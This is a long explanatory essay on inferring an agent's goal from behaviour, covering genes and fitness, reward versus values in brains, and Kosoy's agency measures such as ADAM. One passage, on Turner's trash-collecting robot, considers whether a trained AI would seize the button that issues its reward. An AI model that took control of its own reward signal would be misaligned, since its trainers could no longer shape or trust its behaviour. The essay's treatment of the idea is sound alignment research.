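Distorters and imprinted genes are exceptional, but a broader objection applies even when all the genes in a body benefit from the same behaviour. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in the early 1990s that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. On their view, an animal has mechanisms that respond to particular cues. These mechanisms exist because responding to those cues led to more descendants in the past, but nothing in the animal checks whether it still does.

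Okasha discusses two cases that fit this description. Portia spiders take long detours to reach their prey and look as if they have planned the route, but experiments show that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision. Freshwater plankton move up and down during the day in response to light. This probably helps them avoid predators, yet experimenters can move them with artificial lamps.

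Human birth rates are the most familiar evidence. People in rich countries could afford to raise more children than almost any of their ancestors, and they have fewer. South Korea's fertility rate was 0.72 children per woman in 2023, about a third of what would keep its population steady. One might reply that small families are a good investment because each child gets more support. That would rescue the fitness explanation only if small families ended up with more descendants than larger ones, and at 0.72 children per woman they have a lot of ground to make up. It is more natural to say that people want sex, comfort, status and companionship, and that contraception has weakened the link between these things and children. (Whether such wants are best described as reward or as values depends on how we treat the brain.)

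New environments help with goal inference because they can separate goals that used to coincide. Suppose an animal makes ten two-way choices in its ancestral environment, and each time it follows a certain cue, which is also good for its fitness. Following the cue and increasing fitness each score 10 bits as goals, so these choices can't be used to distinguish them. The animal then makes ten more choices in a new environment. It still follows the cue every time, but only five of these choices are good for its fitness. The cue's score rises to 20 bits. Fitness's score falls to 5.6 bits, because only 15 of the 20 choices were good for fitness and about 2.1% of random policies would do at least as well.

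The same problem arises when the boundary is drawn around the genes. In the calculation with 16 possible wirings, the actual wiring produced the most offspring because its tastes suited the food available. If the sour food became the most nourishing, another wiring would produce more offspring, and fitness would explain the genes' output less well too.

### Giving the goal to the process

A defender of fitness can answer that the goal belongs to natural selection, which shaped the organism. A modern person's behaviour may be bad for fitness, but selection favoured the desires behind it because they increased fitness.

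Okasha separates talk of agency in the products of evolution, such as organisms, from talk of agency in the process itself, and thinks the second often causes confusion. *Concepts of agency in biology* notes that biologists who treat living things "as if" they were agents do not usually treat evolution that way. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, quote the biologist Ernst Mayr's remark that "historical processes, however, cannot act purposefully." Their own criterion is whether a system can model the outcomes of actions it might take, which people can do but evolution and the weather cannot.

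Kosoy's scoring rule has no such requirement and can be applied even to a thermostat. But it needs a boundary, and it is hard to draw one around selection. Selection consists of differences in survival and reproduction, which arise partly from the organisms and partly from the predators, diseases and winters that kill them. A boundary that included all of this would leave little outside for the agent to act on.

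The reply makes more sense as a claim about function. When a honeybee eats eggs laid by other workers, biologists sometimes say that it wants the queen's offspring to be reared instead. As Okasha explains, this describes why the behaviour evolved, not what happens in the bee's nervous system. An observer interested in function can restrict the record to the environments in which the behaviour evolved. Fitness will then score well, but that result depends on the observer's choice of which situations to count. An AI that applied the same restriction to work out what somebody wants today would ignore most of that person's life.

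### Does a gene lineage have a policy?

Even a single gene may not have a policy. Wilson reports Okasha's view that genes show neither goal-directedness nor flexible behaviour, so the only reason to treat them as agents is that some traits are adaptations for the benefit of genes.

A physical piece of DNA responds to its surroundings in a limited way. Its inputs are the chemical conditions in the cell, including marks that depend on which parent it came from, and its outputs are the molecules made from it. The t haplotype disables competing sperm in males, but females pass it on at the ordinary rate, so its policy has at least two branches. In Haig's models, an allele's strategy is a pair of numbers that specify how active it should be when it comes from the mother and when it comes from the father.

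The alternatives are harder to specify. Gardner and Welch use the traits of other possible alleles, and require each trait to be under the gene's sole control. They admit that this severely limits what can count as an adaptation of a gene, since most traits depend on many genes and on the environment. The optimisation score doesn't need this requirement, because it replaces the gene's policy and holds the rest of the mouse fixed. But it does need a probability for each alternative. If the alternatives are single mutations, most will be neutral or harmful, and the actual gene will score well. If they include every DNA sequence of the same length, almost none will do anything useful, and the actual gene's score will be enormous.

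Treating a lineage as the agent, instead of one piece of DNA, creates another difficulty. Gardner and Welch argue that an allele is better understood as a strategy than as an agent, because it is tied to a particular trait. A lineage of identical copies likewise has one fixed policy, repeated in many bodies. If the lineage includes mutated copies, its behaviour can change over time, but mutations are not a response to anything it has encountered.

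The period over which success is measured also matters. Gardner and Welch measure a gene's success over one generation, in which the father's t haplotype always gains from a higher transmission rate. But the lineage is thought to be at least 1.5 million years old, and over a longer period a successful t haplotype becomes common, so it is paired with another copy more often in embryos that die. A utility function for the lineage has to specify when the copies are counted, and the best policy may depend on the date.

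### Is fitness a short goal to describe?

The simplicity penalty applies to a program that computes the utility of a whole history of the world, not to a short phrase like "leave many descendants". For a gene, such a program might count the DNA positions in the next generation that received their material from inside the agent boundary. It would need a physical description of copying, but wouldn't have to include the gene's sequence.

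Naming the sequence in the goal would be a mistake, partly because of its length. The t haplotype is 30 to 40 million base pairs long, so writing it out at two bits per base would take 60 to 80 million bits before any compression. It would also make the goal trivial, like the goal "do exactly what was done". Every alternative policy comes from a different sequence, which would leave almost no copies of the original, so the actual gene would look like a perfect optimiser.

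An organism's inclusive fitness is harder to compute, because the program has to determine which births each individual caused and weight them by relatedness. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* describes a common shortcut, adding up an individual's own offspring and those of its relatives. This counts the same offspring twice when one animal helps another, and selection does not always favour genes that increase the total. Relatedness also varies within a single genome. Grafen notes that between human sisters it is 1/2 for most genes, 3/4 for genes on the X chromosome and 1 for mitochondrial genes. He expects the organism to behave as if it were following the 1/2 value, because that group of genes is by far the largest, but the programmer still has to write this choice into the program.

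A record as short as the 26 choices in the worked example would not justify including these details, but a longer one could.

The fitness view also has an advantage over the view that organisms merely carry out adaptations. Suppose an animal has 50 separate mechanisms and each takes 20 bits to describe. A goal that lists them all takes 1,000 bits. If a program for inclusive fitness took 400 bits, it would be preferred unless its optimisation score were more than 600 bits lower. In the ancestral environment the two scores might be close, so fitness would be the inferred goal, for the same reason that "red things" was preferred to the list of everything Alice picked. In a city full of contraceptives and sweet shops, the list could become the inferred goal after several hundred choices.

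## The brain or a part of it as the agent: the case for reward and the case for values

If people's choices are often bad for their fitness, the next candidate for the agent is the brain, which makes those choices. In the worked example, reward scored highest as the brain's goal, and values scored highest as the goal of its planning part. That example specified which options were rewarding but not where the reward came from. In a real brain, some cells produce the reward signal and others learn from it, so an agent boundary can run between them.

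### Reward as an input or an internal event

*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, puts everything the agent cannot change at will outside the agent's boundary. Muscles, bones and sense organs therefore belong to the environment. So does the computation of reward, even if it happens inside an animal's head, because the reward defines the agent's task and the agent must not be able to change it.

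Suppose a creature chooses ten times between a sweet leaf and a bitter one. It always takes the sweet leaf, and its reward circuit fires every time. If the boundary encloses only the learning system, reward is an input to that system. The circuit is outside the boundary, so it stays fixed while we try random policies. Of these, 1 in 1,024 collects ten rewards, so the optimisation score for reward is 10 bits. "Eat sweet leaves" also scores 10 bits, because the circuit fires exactly when the creature eats a sweet leaf.

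Suppose we extend the boundary to include the circuit. A random policy then includes a random circuit, which might fire for sweet leaves, bitter leaves, both or neither. If these are equally likely, a quarter of random policies get ten rewards whatever they eat. The score for reward falls to 2.00 bits, while "eat sweet leaves" still scores 10 bits. We could avoid this drop by defining reward as whatever the original circuit would have rewarded. But the utility function would then have to contain a description of that circuit, just as "obey the device" needed the routing software once the device was part of the agent.

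A still smaller boundary encloses only the planning system as it is at one moment. Learning is then also part of the environment, a process that occasionally rewires the agent. The planner's goal is whatever its current wiring steers it towards, such as the leaf or the company of a friend.

*Agents over Cartesian world models* similarly distinguishes goals about an agent's internal states from goals about its environment. It describes some humans as having both, since they value their own happiness and the state of the world. A goal can also be defined mathematically over things the agent never perceives. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies agents whose reward depends on the true state of the environment, which their observations may not reveal.

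### Rats that stimulate their own brains

As long as sweet leaves and reward always come together, nobody can tell from behaviour which one the learning system is pursuing, but an electrode can separate them.

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave each rat a lever that switched on a weak current. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, spent at least three quarters of their time pressing the lever. They mostly stopped when the experimenters turned the current off. One rat averaged more than 700 presses an hour, and another, with its electrode in a different region, averaged about 1,900. At some other sites, the current had no such effect or the rats avoided the lever.

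Suppose the creature with the leaves makes ten more choices, between a sweet leaf and a lever of this kind, and always picks the lever. Reward fits all 20 choices and scores 20 bits. "Eat sweet leaves" fits only 10 and scores 0.77. Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy ran a harsher version of this test in 1965, giving rats a short daily session in which they could press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region that regulates hunger and other bodily needs, neglected the food lever to the point of starvation.

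The rat's response to electrical brain stimulation is good evidence that the agent's goal is reward if the boundary encloses only the learning system. If the boundary encloses the whole brain, the result is harder to interpret because the current enters the agent through a wire that bypasses its normal inputs. An observer could say that the rat pursues stimulation, or that the experimenters have damaged an agent that used to pursue food.

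### Dopamine as a teaching signal

Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. The neurons fired when a monkey unexpectedly received juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light predicted the juice, they fired at the light instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment it was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this pattern resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning, the *reward prediction error*:

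δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the future reward predicted in the previous situation, V(s′) is the prediction in the new situation, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose the juice is worth 1, nothing follows it, and the monkey corrects its prediction by half of each error. The first drink produces an error of 1 and raises the prediction to 0.5. The second produces an error of 0.5 and raises it to 0.75. The third produces an error of 0.25 and raises it to 0.875. If the fourth drink does not arrive, the error is −0.875.

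The signal also appears to cause learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons just as a fully expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about a cue they would otherwise have largely ignored.

These findings give Sutton and Barto's boundary some anatomical support, since midbrain cells send the signal to the striatum and the cortex, where much of the learning happens. But they do not show that the animal is trying to obtain reward, because a signal that controls a system isn't necessarily the system's goal. A thermostat's error signal controls the boiler, for example, but we don't usually describe the signal as the boiler's goal.

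Ainslie (2024), a psychiatrist known for his work on self-control, gives a different argument for reward in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*. Natural selection takes generations to correct a desire that has become harmful, so he concludes that within one lifetime, reward must shape any stable goal. This is a strong argument against fitness as the brain's goal, but a weaker one against values, because reward could shape a goal without being that goal.

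### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent decades distinguishing two things that the word "reward" usually covers. *Wanting* is the pull that makes an animal approach something, and *liking* is the pleasure of getting it. He measures liking in rats by their facial expressions. A rat licks its lips at sugar and gapes at a bitter taste, much as a human baby does.

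Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed almost all of the dopamine in the striatum of some rats. The animals no longer sought food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when sugar water touched their tongues. Conversely, stimulating the hypothalamus can make a rat eat much more without increasing its liking reactions, such as lip licking. This suggests that at least some of the rats that pressed a lever thousands of times were not enjoying it much.

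A 2013 experiment by Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, shows the separation especially clearly. They taught rats that the appearance of a certain lever meant a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats severely salt-deficient, which they had never been before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, before they had tasted salt while deficient. Every outcome connected with that lever had been unpleasant, so a system that only repeated actions that had been rewarded would have stayed away.

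"Reward" could therefore mean the dopamine signal, the pleasure or the bodily need that the salt would meet, and these are three different utility functions. A defender of reward can still choose whichever fits best, but has to say which one.

### Changing what an outcome is worth

In *outcome devaluation* experiments, researchers make a food less attractive after an animal has learned how to get it. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever and gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection that made them ill. When the lever was returned, pressing it delivered nothing, so the rats could not learn during the test that it led to something unpleasant. The rats that had been ill still pressed less. They must have used their knowledge of the pellets, which a simple history of rewarded presses does not contain.

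Adams later found that rats that had earned 100 pellets in training pressed the lever less after the devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. A plausible goal to infer for the first group is "get food that is good to eat", while "press the lever" fits the second group better. An observer who watched only the training would find no difference between the groups.

The two kinds of control depend on different parts of the brain. Henry Yin and colleagues found that rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum continued to respond to devaluation even after long training. Damage to the rear of the inner part made new behaviour habitual from the start. So drawing the agent's boundary around the rear inner region might give a goal about food, while drawing it around the outer region might give a goal about levers. It is unclear how far this applies to people. In 2018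 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in human volunteers through long training.

### Would people plug in?

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that would give them any experiences they liked. While floating in a tank, they would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just to have the experience of doing so.

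Most people say they would not connect to Nozick's experience machine, though nearly everybody should accept if pleasant experience were all that people cared about. In Dan Weijers's study of students, 84% would not connect. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found a smaller majority, with 29% willing to use the machine.

But the answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. Felipe De Brigard told people that they were already in the machine by mistake and asked whether they wanted to stay. When he said nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay, compared with 87% when he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail. Even when the real life was a multimillionaire artist's in Monaco, only half wanted to leave. Much of the original refusal to enter the machine may therefore be a preference for the life one already has.

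People's choices also depend on the technology. Hindriks and Douven found that 53% would take a pill with similar effects on experience, compared with 29% who would use the machine. Weijers asked another group to advise a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, and slightly more than half recommended the machine.

These surveys weaken the case for values, but they don't restore the case for pure reward, because someone who prefers the status quo is not maximising pleasure when the machine offers more of it. Hypothetical choices are relevant to goal inference because a policy includes what a person would do in situations that never arise. But the surveys record what people say they would do, and a person who had already spent a week in the machine might choose differently, as the rats did once they had felt the current.

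### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into two parts, which makes these boundaries easier to draw. The *Learning Subsystem* is mainly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which make up about 96% of the human brain by volume. He thinks it starts life with almost no useful content and acquires the rest by learning. The *Steering Subsystem* is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes largely specify its circuits. It controls innate reactions and supplies the rewards from which the Learning Subsystem learns.

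The Learning Subsystem first produces a thought, such as a plan to walk to the kitchen. Parts of it that have learned to anticipate bodily consequences then predict that the plan will probably lead to something salty. The Steering Subsystem combines that prediction with the body's current need for salt and sends back a reward, positive or negative. A positive reward strengthens the plan, and the person gets up. Because the reward responds to the thought, it can arrive before any salt does. This would explain why the salt-deprived rats ran to a lever that had only ever led to something unpleasant.

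We can then draw the agent's boundary in three places. If the agent is the Learning Subsystem, reward is an input, as in Sutton and Barto's scheme. If the agent is both subsystems together, reward passes between two of its parts, and the inferred goal is more likely to concern salt, warmth or company. If the agent is the Steering Subsystem alone, its outputs include rewards, and we would have to ask what it is trying to teach the Learning Subsystem.

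One objection to Byrnes is that he divides the brain too sharply. Cortical areas appear in similar places in most people, and some neuroscientists believe that genes determine much more of these areas' content than he allows. A weaker version of his view would still support the boundary if the cells that supply reward are distinct from most of the cells that learn from it.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the aim

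The alignment researcher Alex Turner accepts much of Byrnes's picture but objects to treating reward as the goal of anything that learns from it. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) describes a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends." Hardly any of these thoughts were about reward, so the person comes to care more about pizza and friends, and only slightly more about reward.

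Turner's second example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. If the robot later understands that the button changes its future behaviour, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and leave the rubbish on the floor. Turner thinks most people do not seek direct stimulation of their reward circuits for the same reason. They care about their dogs, for instance, and can foresee that the stimulation would make them stop caring.

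He also answers the argument that training selects whichever agents get the most reward. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot gets a reward only when it reaches a red object, training favours robots that seek red objects as strongly as robots that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce organisms that pursue it.

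Under Turner's test, a "reward optimizer" must reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. The optimisation score applies the same test, but the result depends on whether learning is inside the agent boundary.

Suppose an animal gets a reward for choosing the left of two levers, and it chooses left 10 times. The reward then moves to the right lever. The animal chooses left 3 more times, learns that the reward has moved, and chooses right 27 times.

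| Record | Goal: choose left | Goal: get reward |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 choices | 13.00 bits | 4.44 bits |
| All 40 choices | 0.01 bits | 26.61 bits |

The first 13 choices approximate what the planner would do if nothing rewired it, and they favour "choose left" by more than 8 bits. All 40 choices show the policy of the learning system, which follows the reward when it moves. Turner's argument is convincing for the planner at a given moment, but someone who draws the boundary around the learning system over a long period can accept all of it and still infer that the goal is reward.

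Critics also object to the argument's scope. A later note in the essay restricts it to *model-free* methods, in which reward adjusts behaviour without explicit planning. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. For example, AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, is rewarded for winning and searches ahead for moves that lead to a win. People plan ahead too, and the salt experiment suggests that even rats don't rely on model-free learning alone.

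Turner partly concedes that people seek reward. He thinks most of us, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, which is a choice for reward by his own test. He expects such motives to be real but weaker than our others.

In slides from 2026, the philosopher de Font Reaulx suggested a middle position between the two. In the standard model, the agent both learns from reward and aims for it. In his alternative, the agent aims for an underlying value that it doesn't know for certain, and reward is one kind of evidence about that value. For example, a person who wants a donut wants it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even though they haven't been punished for eating one. If people work this way, drawing the boundary around the learning system would make reward an input but not the goal.

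### Did the genes specify the values?

Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that the Steering Subsystem cannot directly reward friendship and honesty. If it did, the reward view and the values view would largely agree. A gene can help build a circuit that responds to signals from the eye, because those signals arrive at a predictable place. But a person learns the concept of death, and the genome does not determine in advance which cells will represent it, so genes cannot wire that concept to fear. Turner infers that genes supply fairly simple rewards, and that most human values develop from these through experience.

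A circuit could evolve to detect a concept by its location in the brain if concepts form in roughly the same place in everyone. Turner replies that people who are blind from birth develop a very different layout of brain areas. A circuit tuned to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet they care about others just as much. He put the probability that genes use some such workaround to reach a range of interesting mental events at less than 4%. He raised this to 8% after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo and later lowered it to 3%.

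Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, raised a better objection in the discussion below the essay. He argued that evolution had built elaborate systems for regulating the body long before the cortex existed, and that the newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting signals from those systems. In his account, when someone thinks about a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon, the old fear circuits respond, so the learned concept is connected to them without any gene having to locate it. Turner thought some of this probably happens, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

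Another commenter proposed *proxy matching*, in which a crude innate detector picks out a target during a critical period and a learned concept then takes over. For example, a newly hatched chick follows and becomes attached to any large moving object nearby, which is normally its mother but can be a human or a glider. Turner replied that imprinting relies on things the chick can see directly, so it does not solve the problem for concepts such as being cheated. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, agreed that genes influence values, and said the question was how they do so without access to what the brain has learned.

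Some of the disagreement is over the word "directly". A third commenter suggested dropping it and asking whether a given value is easier to change by altering a person's genes or their upbringing. This question can at least be stated mathematically, though nobody can run the experiment on people.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller's essay *The heritability of human values* cites heritability as evidence against Turner and Pope. Heritability is the share of the differences within a population that comes from genetic differences, and it is substantial for many human traits and attitudes. One commenter agreed that values are largely genetic but objected that heritability could not support the claim. Turner has replied similarly, using the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable even though selection had little opportunity to build circuits for algebra. Genes could affect this ability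 by changing how a person learns.

The debate matters for goal inference because of the simplicity penalty. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code to describe, and that an adult's likes and desires would take millions or billions. If a line takes 100 bits, reward takes 3,000 lines and values take 3 million, then values carry an extra penalty of almost 300 million bits. An 80-year life contains about 1.7 billion waking seconds, so at one two-way choice per second, values would have to outscore reward by about 0.18 bits per choice to offset this, which is possible. At 3 billion lines, the penalty is far larger than any score possible over a lifetime of such choices.

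But those lines describe everything an adult likes, including flavours of crisps. A description of what a person cares about on reflection may be much shorter. And if the boundary encloses only the Learning Subsystem, the reward goal doesn't need the 3,000 lines, only a reference to the input on which the reward arrives.

### Several agents in one head

The brain may have several goals, although we have so far treated each boundary as enclosing something with only one. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) describe separate circuits in the hypothalamus for feeding, drinking, mating and other needs, each with its own built-in behaviour. Other circuits learn more flexible goals, and the striatum can be seen as a "parliament" that settles conflicts between them. They think addiction and rumination occur when the system gets stuck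 on a single goal.

In Kulveit's similar picture, evolution sets a target for some variable, such as not being hungry, and the brain learns ways to maintain it. The variable and the learned machinery around it then look like a small agent inside the person.

We can infer a single goal for an animal that has several drives. Suppose an animal makes 20 choices between food and water and takes food 12 times. "Get food" scores 1.99 bits and "get water" 0.20. If the animal took food whenever it was more hungry than thirsty, and water otherwise, then "meet the more urgent need" scores 20 bits and takes only slightly longer to describe. Ainslie cites brain-imaging studies that support a common currency, a single scale on which the brain compares different motives. If the brain weighed hunger against thirst well enough on this scale, the drives together would behave like one agent.

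The brain may not have a consistent exchange rate between different goods. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, argues that animals evolved internal valuations because these help them choose efficiently among actions with very different drawbacks and benefits. A perfectly efficient animal would value everything on one consistent scale, but Spurrett finds that no organism does. Representing and processing values takes resources, and the signals inside a body can be ambiguous. Artificial sweeteners, for example, activate receptors that evolved to detect digestible sugar.

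Conflict can also arise over time. Many experiments find that people and animals discount delayed rewards roughly according to

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k is the degree of impatience. Take a reward of 6 on Friday and a reward of 10 on the following Monday, with k equal to 1 per day. Ten days before the Friday, they are worth 0.55 and 0.71, so the person plans to wait. On Friday they are worth 6 and 2.5, and the person takes the smaller one. Ainslie thinks that temporary preferences of this kind are what distinguish an addiction from an ordinary goal, and would reserve the word "goal" for objectives that survive them. An observer who accepts this must discount many of the person's actual choices, and behaviour alone does not say which ones.

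A utility function can always accommodate such reversals if it includes the date, the person's mood and whichever drive was winning at the time. Each addition makes its description longer. Eventually, separate short goals for separate parts may explain the behaviour more cheaply than one long goal for the whole, and the method then gives a list of agents where we wanted a person. (Kosoy has a reply to this, which we consider when we test her proposals on nested agents.)

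Even when one goal fits the whole, it may not be the goal of any of the parts. For example, a couple might eat out every Friday. He prefers Indian food and she prefers Thai, but they always go to an Italian restaurant because neither of them minds it. If we treat the couple as the agent, we infer that their goal is Italian food. An assistant that pursued this goal by booking the best Italian restaurant every week would give neither of them the dinner they wanted.

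## Letting an agency score choose the boundary

In every calculation so far, somebody drew the agent boundary by hand and then looked for a goal. Kosoy thinks a mathematical procedure could in principle find both. We would list all the programs that the universe is running, score each one as an agent, and keep those with high scores. Each program's inputs and outputs define its boundary, so selecting the agents also selects their boundaries.

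In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy asks what a person's inputs and outputs are. They might be light on the retina and muscle contractions, or electrical signals at the edge of the brain or the cortex. An inner monologue might count too. Even if we knew the answer, we would have trouble conveying it to an AI. If we attached sensors to someone's muscles, the AI might learn to treat the sensors as the person's outputs. Kosoy proposes to solve this with an *agent detector*, a mathematical operation that takes a hypothesis about the universe and returns the agents in it. It has to determine which programs are running and which of those are agents.

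### Which programs is the universe running?

Most theories of ideal agents are *Cartesian*, meaning that they start with the agent already separated from its environment. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, object that this division is not a clearly defined property of the physical universe. To get from the laws of physics to what an agent observes, a Cartesian theory needs a *bridge rule*, such as a description of where a robot's camera is and which voltages count as pixels. A bridge rule for a random clump of dust takes about as many bits to specify. Before it has any data, a Cartesian agent therefore considers itself about as likely to be the dust as the robot.

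Kosoy and Appel start instead from hypotheses that cover physics and computation together. Each hypothesis describes what the physical world might be like, what every program might output, and how the two are connected. (The "infra-Bayesian" part is a way of handling uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of just one. The agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set.)

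On this view, a program is running if the world would be different had the program's output been different. We can imagine a different output, even though the output is a mathematical fact, because a hypothesis can leave it open, just as most of us don't know the billionth digit of pi.

Suppose there are two programs, A and B, each of which outputs 0 or 1, and a world that contains only a lamp. According to our hypothesis, the lamp is on exactly when A outputs 1. In fact both programs output 1, so the lamp is on. Changing A's output to 0 would turn the lamp off, but changing B's would not, so A is running and B isn't.

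Now suppose the lamp is on exactly when A and B agree. Changing either output alone turns the lamp off, but changing both leaves it on. The world determines only that the two outputs match, not what each one is. Kosoy and Appel allow for mixed cases like this, in which computations are partly realised or "entangled".

The *bridge transform* generalises this test. It takes a hypothesis about physics and program outputs and adds a third component, the set of alternative outputs compatible with the same physical facts. When the lamp depends on A alone, that set contains "A = 1, B = 1" and "A = 1, B = 0". The physical world contains the facts about computation that all members of the set share.

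This test rules out many contrived agents. For example, somebody could write a table that translates the vibrations of a rock's atoms into the moves of a strong chess program, so that the rock appears to play chess. But if the program chose different moves, the atoms would vibrate in the same way and only the table would have to change. The program ran on the table writer's computer, not in the rock.

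### Restating a brain as a program

A candidate agent is now a program instead of a region of space, so we have to restate the earlier candidates. The brain becomes a program that takes the history of incoming nerve signals and returns the outgoing ones. The body becomes a program that takes light, sound, food and germs and returns responses such as movements and fevers. The imaginary creature's genes become a program that takes the chemical conditions in an embryo and returns one of the 16 wirings.

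In this description, a brain and the same brain under a hat are the same program, even though they are different regions of space. A computer that responded identically to every history would run that program too. But a single brain corresponds to several programs, depending on whether we read the output at the edge of the cortex, at the brainstem or at the muscles.

Programs also help with the problem of the incomplete record, because the right program specifies the whole policy, not just the part an observer saw. An AI that had identified this program would still need to decide how much each situation counts. Kosoy's measure, described below, uses its prior partly for this purpose.

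However, the bridge transform doesn't choose between candidates when one contains another. The brain's program is part of the body's program, much as a spelling checker is part of a word processor, and both run whenever the person moves. The transform rules out the chess-playing rock but keeps the genes, body, brain and planning part. Only the agency score can rank these, and we discuss later whether it does so sensibly.

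### Thoughts as inputs and outputs

Kosoy's more recent models give the agent a computer on which it can run programs while deciding what to do. The agent's policy then includes which programs it runs and how it uses the results. To specify such an agent, we have to give its source code and also say which physical events count as running a program and receiving the result. Kosoy has suggested that the agency score may need an extra penalty for the length of this specification.

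A shopkeeper sells 17 chairs at £24 each and works out the total in her head. We could describe her as an agent that sends "17 × 24" to an internal calculator and receives "408". Kosoy requires that any computation the agent supposedly runs is actually running. If the shopkeeper just guessed 408, no multiplication took place and this description is wrong. Kosoy considers the requirement necessary but possibly too weak, because it doesn't establish that the multiplication caused the answer the agent received.

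*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* speculates that a measure of this kind would treat some of a person's inner mental life as input and output. The agent boundary would then run through the person's thinking, with mental arithmetic and perhaps inner speech on the outside and whatever asks the questions on the inside. That agent would be smaller than the brain and might not match any anatomical part of it.

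It also means that goal inference would no longer depend on outward behaviour alone. Two shopkeepers who always quote the same prices could have different policies if one multiplies to get them and the other looks them up in a memorised table.

### Kosoy's 2023 measure, term by term

Kosoy calls her newer agency score the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. For a policy π, it is

ADAM(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

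where the minimum covers every policy π′ whose expected utility is at least as high as that of π.

U is a utility function, as before. M is a programming language that represents the agent's beliefs. Before seeing any evidence, the agent considers an environment more likely if a short program in M can generate it, so choosing M means choosing a prior. If a man carries an umbrella on a sunny day, we can explain it with an odd goal (he likes carrying umbrellas) or with an ordinary goal and an odd belief (he wants to stay dry and expects rain). K(U, M) is the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the prior together, so an odd goal and an odd belief are both penalised.

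The term min K(π′) replaces the random draws of Kosoy's earlier rule. It is the length of the shortest program for any policy that serves the goal at least as well as the agent's actual policy. The agent's success is unremarkable if a very short program could match it, but if even the shortest one is long, the agent must contain a lot of machinery that serves the goal.

Take a delivery robot whose policy needs a 1,000-bit program, and compare four goals with invented numbers.

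| Goal | Shortest policy that does as well | Goal and prior | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver parcels quickly | 900 bits | 60 bits | 840 bits |
| Keep moving | 20 bits | 15 bits | 5 bits |
| Do exactly what this robot does | 1,000 bits | about 1,000 bits | about 0 |
| Indifferent to everything | 5 bits | 5 bits | 0 |

The robot's inferred goal is to deliver parcels quickly, and its agency score is 840 bits. A policy 100 bits shorter could deliver parcels just as well, so the extra 100 bits in the robot's policy might describe quirks, such as turning left when both routes are equally good.

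The copying goal, "do exactly what this robot does", scores about zero for any policy. Its utility function has to contain the robot's policy to check whether behaviour matches it, so the function is about as long as the policy. The robot's policy is itself one of the policies that do as well as the robot, so the shortest of these can't be any longer, and the two terms roughly cancel.

A computable policy can't score much more than the length of its program, so Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. A rock's policy takes only a few bits to describe, so its score must be tiny. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, is uncomputable and has an infinite score. It considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. As with K(U), changing the programming language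 changes the score by at most a constant.

Little else is known about ADAM. For example, a machine with n internal states takes roughly n log n bits to describe, but Kosoy leaves open whether its score can grow even in proportion to n. She also gives two variants that return to drawing policies at random, with simple policies more likely. Each draw has a probability of at least about 2^-K of producing the shortest adequate policy, where K is that policy's length, so the simpler variant can't score much higher than ADAM. Whether all three scores agree up to a constant is also open.

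### When copying the brain wins

ADAM and its variants avoid the problem mentioned earlier, that the goal "act exactly as this brain would" can score higher than any ordinary goal. A commenter on Leake's summary raised this problem, assuming that every sequence of actions is equally likely in the random draw.

If a person makes n two-way choices, the copying goal has an optimisation score of n bits, or n − K(brain) after the simplicity penalty.

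Nobody serves their values perfectly, so values have a lower optimisation score, which we can write as cn, with c below 1. If 90% of the person's choices agree with her values, c is about 0.53. Values are left with cn − K(values). The copying goal therefore wins once

n > (K(brain) − K(values)) / (1 − c)

For a made-up brain of 1,000,000 bits and values of 10,000 bits, this happens after about 2.11 million choices.

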